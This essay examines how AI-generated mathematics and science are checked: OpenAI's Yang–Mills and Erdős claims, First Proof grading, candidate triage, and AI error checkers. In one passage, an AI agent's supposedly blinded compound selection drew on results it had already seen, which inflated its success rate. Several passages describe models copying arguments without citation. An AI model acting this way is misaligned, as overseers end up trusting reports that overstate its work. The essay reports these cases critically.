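Peter Woit of Columbia University says that OpenAI has not solved the Yang-Mills problem, at least for the purposes of the Millennium Prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points to the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. Roughly, a weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations to a theory must have some limit, but not that the limit behaves as it should. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence, and that it was "extremely misleading" of the company to present the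 work as part of the prize problem. He adds that OpenAI had also claimed to prove the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and that the physicists had released nothing about that.

Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". He and Woit could both be right, since a theorem can be important without being the one required for the prize. Woit's objection doesn't depend on any mistake in the code, so rerunning Lean can't resolve it.

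The written proof also needs its own check. In the Navier–Stokes case, Hansen's team found that the Lean code and the paper gave different arguments. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. If so, Lean has not verified the proof in the paper.

Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several of the Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalised them in Lean. The proof of problem 397 was correct, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had appeared on a 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students.

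### From 700 problems to 13 useful answers

OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model attempted and how many manuscripts it published, but not what happened in between. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give the numbers for every stage of a similar project at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, they ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia checked whether its answers were correct using a filter written in ordinary language rather than Lean.

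The filter passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these down to 27 promising ones for experts to study. The team eventually marked 200 of the 212 as right or wrong and the other 12 as ambiguous.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that passed the AI's own filter | 212 | – |
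| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, and addressed the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 | 2.5% |

The mathematicians graded about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question, and 40 for each one that seemed new. The table doesn't show how many good answers the filter rejected, because the team graded only those that passed. The quick first reading may have missed some too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized speed at that stage and that this may have made their judgments noisier.

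The drop from 63 to 13 is the most surprising. In the other 50 cases, Aletheia had solved a problem that nobody meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some statements on the website had missing conditions or copying errors. More often, Aletheia misread a technical term with more than one accepted meaning because nobody had told it which conventions the website used. For problem 75, the website had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had worded it wrongly.

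A perfect proof checker would not have caught these misreadings. If someone had formalised the same misread statements, Lean could have accepted all 63 correct answers, even though 50 of them (79%) did not address the intended question. That percentage probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's manuscripts, because the Erdős list is an unusually informal source of problems and the model was older. But it is a good reason to ask, for every formalised result, who compared the formal statement with the original question.

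Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there and worked out the other three itself. Of the remaining five answers, two resolved a whole problem and three resolved part of one. The team judged that none of these five would make a research paper on its own, although people and AI systems later extended one of them into a paper.

Searching the literature and working out what each question meant took longer than checking the proofs. The team at one point thought it had nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as its members and outside experts found earlier work, and it could fall again. Feng and colleagues think it very plausible that other mathematicians found the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument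 from its training data without citing its source.

OpenAI's figures can't support this comparison, because nobody outside the company knows how many other answers the model rated as correct. The figure of 4,000 may also be misleading. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had proposed the problems itself, in which case the set may be skewed towards questions it could answer. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

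### How First Proof graded its answers

Tests of what AI can do in mathematics are more useful if people who don't sell AI choose the questions. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper posing ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved each one in roughly five pages or less, but had never posted or presented the answers. They put encrypted solutions online and released the key on 13 February, so until then a model could search the internet freely without finding the answers.

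This first round had no formal grading. Anyone could take part, participants ran their own systems, and mathematicians discussed the results in an online forum. Nobody could confirm that a system had worked without human help. OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The second round was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built on public models. One technical failure left 39 answers for about 30 specialists to grade. The organisers gave each answer a random animal name to hide which system had written it, and at least two referees judged each answer independently.

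Referees sorted the answers into four groups: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Only the first two counted as passes. An answer with a mathematical error or gap was classed as minor rather than major revisions if the referee was so confident an expert could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer, and two more problems had an answer that might be fixed with substantial work. No single system passed seven. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four to five problems right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). One system impressed the referees on a problem about random processes with a correct argument quite unlike the human one. No system made substantial progress on a problem about the geometry of four-dimensional boxes.

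Answers could pass despite poor citations, because the organisers told referees to give any correct and comprehensible answer at least "minor revisions". By a count of the organisers' summary, referees found missing or wrong references in 23 of the 39 answers. Several answers to one geometry problem borrowed phrases and the labels in the argument from an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, without citing that paper. The organisers say a human author who did this would have faced an accusation of plagiarism.

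Referees also noticed that the gaps tended to be in the hardest steps, which the AI systems rushed through while writing out routine steps in great detail. The systems sometimes wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". This makes a proof slower to check, because readers can no longer use the length of a passage to judge where the difficulty lies.

The test also gives a rough idea of how long careful grading takes. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 answers, which comes to about a day and a half of work per answer. By comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers to all ten problems cost $117. At the referees' pace, one person would need about 1,100 working days, or five years, to grade 722 manuscripts. That is far less than the 180 years it would take at three months per manuscript, but it is probably too low, because First Proof's answers were at most 12 pages long and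 each problem already had a human solution. The organisers also needed several rounds of invitations to find three willing specialists per problem.

First Proof admitted only publicly available models to its second round, so it doesn't show how good OpenAI's October model is. Outsiders could test that model in the same way only if OpenAI let them run it on their own questions.

### Can machines also explain the proofs?

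Terence Tao argues that correct proofs are becoming abundant while usable exposition remains scarce. His test for understanding a result is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions, and a file of Lean code doesn't prepare anyone for that.

Early readers of OpenAI's manuscripts had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and found that they cited other people's work better than before. These reactions cover only a handful of texts, but Lee's example is telling because her colleague already knew the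 problem and wanted to read the solution.

One reply is that a machine that can write a proof can also explain it. Woit, a severe critic of OpenAI, makes a version of this point. He reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups had AI agents deriving explanatory documents from it and were making them public. He therefore sees no sense in the physicists' plan to keep the 1,147-page proof secret while they work out how to explain it. First Proof also offers some support, since referees thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a computability theory problem was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution.

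If this reply is right, the shortage of exposition may be temporary. Companies could generate several explanations of each proof for readers with different backgrounds, and readers could ask a model about any step they didn't understand.

The reply has a weakness, because no program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof. If an AI writes an account of a million lines of code, someone still has to check whether it describes the argument in the code. The mismatch that Hansen's team found shows that it may not. An explanation can also fail by rushing through the hardest step, where readers most need help, as many of the First Proof answers did. A convincing test would be to give the explanation to specialists who haven't seen the proof, and see whether they can then explain the main idea, answer questions and use the method on a different problem. The quick publication of the Yang–Mills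 documents doesn't show that anyone can do this after reading them.

Feng and colleagues argue that people should write the papers even when the AI's mathematics is entirely correct, because an author must take responsibility for the accuracy of the proof and its citations, and only a person can do that. They rewrote Aletheia's solutions themselves, keeping the logic and correcting minor inaccuracies.

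For now, much of the explaining depends on people who already know the problems well, and the way companies release results may discourage them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, found that the release covered 16 problems he had worked on for years. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that he wept so hard he woke his daughter. Few people are better able to judge those solutions. But the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and any who agree may be less willing to spend months explaining its results.

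Tao worries that mathematicians will also stop talking to each other about unfinished work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warned that researchers may have an incentive for "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". Other mathematicians often need unfinished ideas to follow a finished proof, so such secrecy would make exposition even scarcer.

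## Which candidates should be tested first?

Experts don't have time to check all of OpenAI's manuscripts or GNoME's crystals, so they have to pick a few.

Suppose a program lists 10,000 candidates, 2% of them are valid, and a laboratory can run 100 tests. If it picks candidates at random, it should find about two valid ones. Suppose it first applies a filter that keeps 95% of valid candidates and 10% of invalid ones. The filter passes 190 of the 200 valid candidates and 980 of the 9,800 invalid ones, so about 16% of the shortlist is valid. The laboratory should then find about 16 valid candidates by testing 100 from the shortlist at random. Finding that many without the filter would take about 800 tests.

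Gains of this size also appear in real data. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) looked back at the search for molecules in TMC-1, a cold gas cloud in space. For each of four past dates, it ranked about 1,400 candidate molecules and took the top 100. These picks included 12 of the 29 molecules that counted as successes, while random choice would have found about two. A simpler ranking, by how easy each molecule would be to detect, found seven, but it did better at the last date, with four successes against two.

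### What the count of 16 leaves out

The top of a ranking often contains many near-duplicates. Suppose the 100 tested candidates came from 20 families of five almost identical crystals, and each family was valid or invalid as a whole. The laboratory would still expect 16 valid results, but only about three separate discoveries. A random selection from the full list would rarely include two crystals from one family, so its two valid results would usually be two discoveries. The filter's advantage would shrink from eightfold to less than twofold.

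Something like this may have happened in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, which reported the 44% success rate mentioned earlier. Most of the compounds the researchers made had the same structure as a known compound, perhaps because they chose only the highest-scoring candidates.

The count also treats every find as equally valuable. *Structure-Based Design of Small Imine Reductase Panels for Target Substrates* tested a program that picks 20 promising enzymes from collections of 45 to 93. The program did about as well as random choice at finding enzymes that converted at least 2% of the starting material, but better at finding those that converted more than 50%. The program's picks always included the best enzyme, while random picks included it at most half the time.

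Finally, the overall share of valid candidates that a filter keeps can hide how it handles unusual ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 valid candidates have unfamiliar structures, and the filter rejects 10 of them but none of the other 180. It keeps 95% of the valid candidates but loses half of the ones chemists would most like to find.

### Duplicate searches and other cheap checks

Removing known compounds takes seconds. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, by Widdowson and Kurlin, describes a search that ignores the unit cell, because the same crystal can be described by many cells. For each atom, the program lists the distances to its 100 nearest neighbours, regardless of element. It uses averages of these lists to find the 100 most similar known crystals, then compares the full lists and the compositions.

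Widdowson and Kurlin ran the search on the A-Lab's 43 products using a desktop computer. It took about 18 seconds for the ICSD and 19 for the Materials Project. They found 42 of the 43 in the Materials Project, as expected, since the A-Lab team chose its targets there. More damagingly, other researchers had already made eight of the products, according to reports dating from 1964 to 2011.

The search also found earlier records that the A-Lab's critics had missed. For Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, Leeman and colleagues had cited a 2022 report, but the search led to one from 1964. For MnAgO₂, Leeman and colleagues had searched by unit cell and missed a 2015 ICSD entry that described the crystal with a different cell. That entry was a hypothetical structure, so it doesn't show that anyone had made the compound by then.

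The program gives a distance, but a chemist still has to decide what distance is too small. Widdowson and Kurlin reject any fixed cut-off because a chain of changes, each smaller than the cut-off, can turn any crystal into any other.

A second quick check, before anyone runs DFT, is to estimate a crystal's energy with CHGNet, a neural network that does this within seconds. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared four AI generators with two simple methods. Random enumeration puts randomly chosen elements into known structures and keeps formulas whose charges balance. Ion exchange swaps elements in known compounds for chemically similar ones. The researchers first discarded everything already in the Materials Project, including 809 of the 1,309 candidates from the generator FTCP. They then used DFT to check 500 candidates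 from each method, and another 500 that had passed CHGNet.

| Method | Stable without CHGNet | Stable after CHGNet | DFT calculations per stable crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 1.4% | 7.6% | 71, falling to 13 |
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 15.2% | 11, falling to 7 |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 42, falling to 6 |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 50, falling to 4 |
| CDVAE and MatterGen | 1.8% and 3.0% | Between 3.8% and 8.8% | 56 and 33, falling to between 11 and 26 |

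The older method of ion exchange had a higher rate of computed stability than every AI generator before the CHGNet filter was applied, but CrystaLLM and FTCP had higher rates than ion exchange afterward. These rates measure only computed stability and don't show how many stable crystals the filter removed.

CHGNet helped less with CDVAE and MatterGen, the two generators that proposed the most new types of structure. Its energy estimates for their crystals were off by about 0.155 electronvolt per atom on average, compared with 0.047 for ion exchange. Szymanski and Bartel suspect these crystals were too unlike the ones CHGNet was trained on. That may not be the whole explanation, because the error was nearly as large for random enumeration (0.139), where the stable share still rose fivefold.

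### How to choose a batch

After the cheap checks, a laboratory can rank the remaining candidates by expected value, which is the chance that a candidate is valid multiplied by its worth if it is. Suppose a close relative of a known crystal has a 40% chance of being valid and a worth of 1, while a possible battery material has a 5% chance and a worth of 20. Their expected values are 0.4 and 1, so the laboratory should test the battery material first unless that test costs more than 2.5 times as much. Someone has to decide what each candidate would be worth, and chemists may reasonably disagree.

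Adding up expected values overstates what a batch of similar candidates is worth, because a second copy of a discovery adds little. A simple remedy is to pick the best candidate, lower the estimated value of similar ones, pick the best of what remains, and repeat. Ten near-identical candidates that share a single 50% chance of success yield nothing half the time and otherwise ten versions of one discovery. Ten unrelated candidates with only a 20% chance each yield two discoveries on average, and nothing 11% of the time.

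A test can also be worth running for what it reveals about other candidates. In active learning, a laboratory tests a small batch, retrains its model on the results and ranks the remaining candidates again. Imagine 100 crystals, each useful for a different purpose, that will all form if two particular metals occupy separate positions and will all fail if the metals mix. Chemists put the chance of separate positions at 10%. A laboratory with 100 tests could ignore these crystals and expect 16 valid results from the earlier shortlist. Or it could test one of the crystals first, then make the other 99 if it forms or spend the remaining 99 tests on the shortlist if it doesn't. This plan yields about 24 valid results on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 16), even though the first test is less likely to succeed than a typical test from the shortlist.

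Laboratories have to balance finding successes now against improving the model that predicts them. *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression* compared ways of choosing experiments to raise pancreatic cancer cells' output of an immune signalling protein. In simulations, always testing the conditions predicted to work best found successes faster, while testing the conditions with the most uncertain predictions produced a more accurate model. The researchers say their subsequent laboratory experiments confirmed the main differences.

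Even a few rounds of testing can save a lot of work. In *Changing the HTS Paradigm*, Dreiman, Bictash and colleagues (2020) reanalysed old drug-screening data. They found that testing 35% of a collection, in as few as three rounds, would typically have recovered about 70% of the active compounds, compared with 35% if the compounds had been chosen at random.

Active learning works poorly when valid candidates are extremely rare, since a model can't learn much from a series of failures. Jakobsen and Weinstein (2026), in *Information-Dense Synthesis for Molecular Discovery*, argue that existing algorithms then do barely better than random guessing. They propose making and testing mixtures of many molecules, then working out which ones were active. For example, if exactly one molecule in 1,024 works, a chemist can find it in ten tests by testing half of them together and repeatedly halving whichever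 group contains it. They have tried the method only in simulations so far. It would not suit crystals made in a furnace, because the ingredients of different targets would react with each other.

### Why some tests should go to rejected candidates

A laboratory that tests only its shortlist learns how often the filter wrongly accepts a candidate, but not how many valid candidates the filter rejects.

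In the example with 10,000 candidates, the filter rejects 8,830, ten of which are valid. If the laboratory spent ten of its 100 tests on randomly chosen rejects, it would give up 1.6 valid results on average. If the filter is as good as claimed, those ten tests would find a valid candidate only about 1% of the time, so a single success would be strong evidence that the filter is much worse than claimed. Ten failures would be only weak evidence that the filter is good, because up to 26% of the rejects could still be valid, by the same calculation as for the ten GNoME entries. Even after 299 failures over many rounds, up to about 88 of the rejects could still be valid.

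To estimate the valid share of the whole list, the laboratory also has to record each candidate's chance of selection. With 90 tests on the shortlist and ten on the rejects, each tested shortlist entry represents 13 entries and each tested reject represents 883. A single valid candidate among the tested rejects would therefore add 883 to the estimated number of valid entries. The laboratory can reduce this problem by testing more rejects from groups where it has reason to doubt the filter, such as unfamiliar structures.

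Checking some low-ranked candidates can show how many good ones a ranking would discard. *RetroTAC* (2026) describes a program that predicts how easily chemists could make PROTACs, drug molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. Its developers used slower software to plan a full synthesis for 800 molecules with high scores and 800 with low scores. The software found a complete solution for 99% of the high-scoring molecules and 51% of the low-scoring ones. A high score was therefore reliable, but a chemist who discarded every low-scoring molecule would lose many that could probably be made. Nobody made these molecules, so the comparison is between two programs.

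Spreading tests out also lets researchers judge a selection rule afterwards. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, chemists tested 241 compounds spread evenly across the region that a simulation had rated as promising. The success rate among the compounds that ChemSTEP, their selection method, would have picked was at least as high as the rate for all 241.

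### Does triage work on results nobody has seen?

Much of the evidence for triage comes from old data, which makes it easy to leak the answers by accident. In *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), an AI agent picked 50 compounds from 1,521 that chemists had already tested. Of its picks, 52% were active, compared with 19.6% of the full set. The prompt described the selection as blinded, but the agent had the results in its database and had already analysed them in the same conversation, so the 52% is not evidence that it can choose well.

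*Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* describes a fair test. Researchers fix the list of candidates, the model and the number of experiments before they see any results. They spend equal budgets testing the model's choices, random choices, a deliberately varied selection, a simple model's choices and an expert's choices. A chosen molecule that nobody can make counts as a failure rather than as missing data.

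One drug-discovery study allows a reasonably close comparison with random choice. *Accelerated hit identification with target evaluation, deep learning and automated labs* used a program called HydraScreen to rank a library of compounds by how well they should block IRAK1, an enzyme linked to cancer and inflammation. Laboratory tests showed that the top 1% of the ranking contained 15.9% of all the active compounds, so the hit rate with triage was about 16 times what random testing would give. The top 1% also contained 23.8% of the strongest blockers. The 16-fold gain is twice that in the example with 10,000 candidates, but it comes from one enzyme, and company researchers were testing their own product.

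### Markets, thresholds and graded status

*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes triage for AI-generated science in general, using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims people should check first. Each claim's status would depend on how thoroughly people have verified it, and would remain provisional until the claim met set conditions for promotion. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes similar levels of checking. Software would run basic checks, people would inspect random samples and anything flagged as suspicious, and high-stakes claims would get a full review.

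The abstract of *The Verification Bottleneck* reports no trial, and nobody seems to have tested the whole scheme. The scheme's market component has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from social science. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) let 162 researchers bet on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. A higher price meant that the traders thought the same result was more likely. The team then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest.

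Ten of the top 12 succeeded (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). The groups are small, and Holzmeister and colleagues call the difference only "suggestive evidence". The prices were useful, but a journal that dismissed the bottom 12 would have been wrong about a third of them. Neither of the two random experiments succeeded. The team had included them to give traders a reason to bet carefully on experiments that would otherwise not be repeated.

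At 41 claims per market, GNoME's list would need more than 9,000 such markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do the trading, which might make it possible to sort millions of hypotheses. They warn that traders could manipulate prices and that similar agents could share the same bias. A bet on whether anyone can make a given crystal may also never be settled, so traders could instead bet on whether a named laboratory will make it by a certain date.

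The other two components could help or harm, depending on how people use them. Thresholds must be reset for each list because base rates differ. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual, which includes both the impossible fluoride in GNoME's archive and any truly new kind of crystal. If the scheme discarded flagged candidates, it would lose the unusual finds that ordinary filters already tend to miss. Sending flagged candidates to an expert would make those finds more likely to be recognized, but it would take more expert time.

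Graded status is easier to adopt because it doesn't require anyone to predict which claims are true. A database could label each GNoME crystal "computed stable" until a laboratory makes it.

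## Can AI systems do the checking?

An AI checker would save experts far more time if they could trust its verdicts outright than if they could only use them to decide what to read first. The best reason to hope for this is that judging one specific objection is often easier than judging a whole argument.

In one competition problem, a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An AI-written solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle, leaving only parallel strips. Expert annotators marked the solution as valid, but Nie and colleagues found the mistake when they re-examined the collection it came from. Once someone doubts the claim, a sketch is enough to refute it. If the top half of a square is left whole and the bottom half is cut into two smaller squares, the vertical cut stops halfway up, and no point is a corner of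 three pieces.

### Proposing errors, then checking each one

Nie and colleagues built a method called OSVERIFY around this idea. It has four steps:

1. **Split the solution.** A language model divides the solution in two, then divides each half again unless it is already simple. Counting the whole solution, this gives up to seven passages.
2. **Propose errors.** The model looks for errors in each passage. It still sees the full solution, so it is less likely to mistake missing context for a gap.
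3. **Validate each error.** The model judges every proposed error 16 times, each time calling it unreal, minor or substantial.
4. **Decide.** The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any single error received. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold.

The model can afford to be overly suspicious in step 2 because step 3 should remove the false alarms.

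The researchers compared this with repeated voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve, and gave them no reference solutions or proof assistant. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. For the last column, the researchers trained the model on proposed errors labelled as substantial or not.

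| Benchmark | Invalid and valid solutions | Repeated voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify competition problems | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If 1% of results are valid, experts would have to review 100 results on average to find each valid one. At the rates for research problems, voting would reduce that number to about 68, and untrained OSVERIFY would reduce it to about 45. More votes wouldn't close the gap, because raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the rate for research problems at about 36%.

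These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance. With only 35 valid research solutions, the 5% limit allows at most one false rejection. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, one false rejection in 35 would be compatible with an underlying false-rejection rate of about 13%.

In a fairer test, the researchers set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVERIFY rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. This is good evidence that the method works on competition problems, but they did not repeat the test on research problems.

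They also tested the underlying idea directly. On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b gave a randomly chosen invalid solution a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one about 68% of the time. When it judged single proposed errors, it ranked a substantial error above one that was minor or not an error at all about 90% of the time. But a stronger AI model, GPT-6 Astra, had labeled which errors were substantial, so the 90% partly measures agreement between the two models.

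### Errors in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues then switched to frontier models and ran OSVERIFY on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVERIFY found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

OSVERIFY also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, as had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review.

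These cases show that an AI checker can find what specialists agree are errors in work at the edge of current mathematics. The case study doesn't report how many other errors the checker missed or how many false alarms the experts had to read.

### Between prose and Lean

Most proofs are in prose, and Lean's library lacks many of the definitions that research papers use. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format between prose and Lean.

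A language model rewrites the proof as short modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language that connects them. It also lists the other modules it depends on. These dependencies cannot form a loop, because that would make the proof circular. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that that module's dependencies are correct. A final step discards objections too minor for the user's purpose. The process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

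One olympiad solution shows why this helps. It proved that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*, but a later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof. The rewritten version put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker flagged the lemma.

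Barkallah and colleagues tested the format on 16 answers from First Proof's second round, in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proofs. About three quarters of the flags were correct in both cases. Nie and colleagues used the method to propose errors and had OSVERIFY's validator, a language model, check each one. The share of invalid solutions rejected on Hard2Verify rose to 94.4%, again with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected.

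Pseudo-formalisation can't guarantee that a proof is correct, because a language model checks it instead of Lean's kernel, and the model can be wrong. A model might also fill a gap in the proof while rewriting it, then approve the repaired version. The researchers reduce this risk by having a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix discrepancies, but that model can make mistakes too.

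### How many errors do AI checkers find in papers?

Outside mathematics, people often cite a much worse figure. *The Verification Bottleneck* states that current AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. The abstract names no source, but the figure matches a May 2025 test in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Son, Hong and colleagues collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors.

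That figure is for o3, a model from April 2025, and averages results from very different tasks. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

Later tests have produced higher figures. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on papers about AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 30 recent preprints. Barkallah and colleagues used mathematics papers that their authors later corrected.

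| Test | Errors to find | Share found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in ten fields | 21% |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 planted errors in AI papers | 60% |
| Barkallah and colleagues | 109 real errors in mathematics papers | About 60% |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors in psychology papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors in astrophysics, 180 in machine learning | 71% and 81% |

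The rows can't be compared directly, because the papers and errors differ. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, especially when a language model plants them, as in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. The errors one model inserts may be the kind that other models check for. The result for real errors in mathematics papers is therefore more convincing evidence of progress, and it came from a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, run eight times on each paper.

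Precision, the share of a checker's flags that are right, is harder to measure. Son and colleagues reported 6.1% for o3, but they counted every flag that wasn't on their list as wrong. They thought few of those flags were real errors. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined all 316 flags a checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They considered only 86 of these substantive, about a quarter of all flags.

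AI checkers that are rarely wrong also tend to raise fewer points. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, GPT-5.4 had 94% precision but raised only 27% of the points on a list based on human reviews. Two Claude Opus models had lower precision, at 71% to 76%, but raised 38% to 39% of the points.

A checker with high recall can still give authors a lot to read. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an author would have had to sort through about 50 per paper. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right.

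### Can AI judge which ideas are good?

Finding an error is a different task from judging whether a hypothesis deserves a test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 did so. When three AI systems rated hypotheses on the same scale, their ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings at 0.35 at most. The AI ratings clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, even when the prompt encouraged extreme scores, so they are little use for deciding which hypotheses to test first.

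The "negate" in the title refers to proposing null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another. All 26 models in the study did this less often than human scientists did. This weakness in generating ideas doesn't show that AI reviewers approve bad papers.

The authors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because authors preferred ideas that resembled their own. Even human conference reviewers agreed only 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the authors' ratings, after which it picked the hypothesis a biologist had preferred 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. The poor results may therefore partly reflect a lack of training on expert judgments. But a model trained this way learns which ideas scientists like, and those ideas may not turn out to be true.

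### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If one AI checker is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several. This works well only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose three checkers each accept 10% of invalid proofs and never reject a valid one. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of invalid proofs get past all three. If half of each checker's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% get past. In a list where 1% of the proofs are valid, a proof that all three accept has a 91% chance of being valid if the mistakes are independent, but only 17% if the checkers share the blind spot. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would barely raise the 17%.

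Language models may share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. A higher rate suggests shared blind spots, although models may also match because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Matches were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so more accurate checkers may also be less independent.

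Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge, but couldn't determine the cause. The human raters may have disagreed with each other, leaving mistakes in the answer key. Where the key is wrong, two judges that answer correctly will seem to share an error.

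Planting errors in scientific papers is one way to measure how much checkers' misses overlap. If two checkers each miss 40% of the errors independently, they should both miss about 16%. A higher share means they tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 times. In his results, seven of the 100 errors were missed by all 11 systems. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

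Pooling the systems' comments was still worthwhile, because together they caught 93 errors and the best one alone caught 71. A person can check an objection even if only one system raises it, but when several systems agree that a paper has no errors, there is nothing specific to check. However, pooling also collects every system's false alarms.

### What to delegate now

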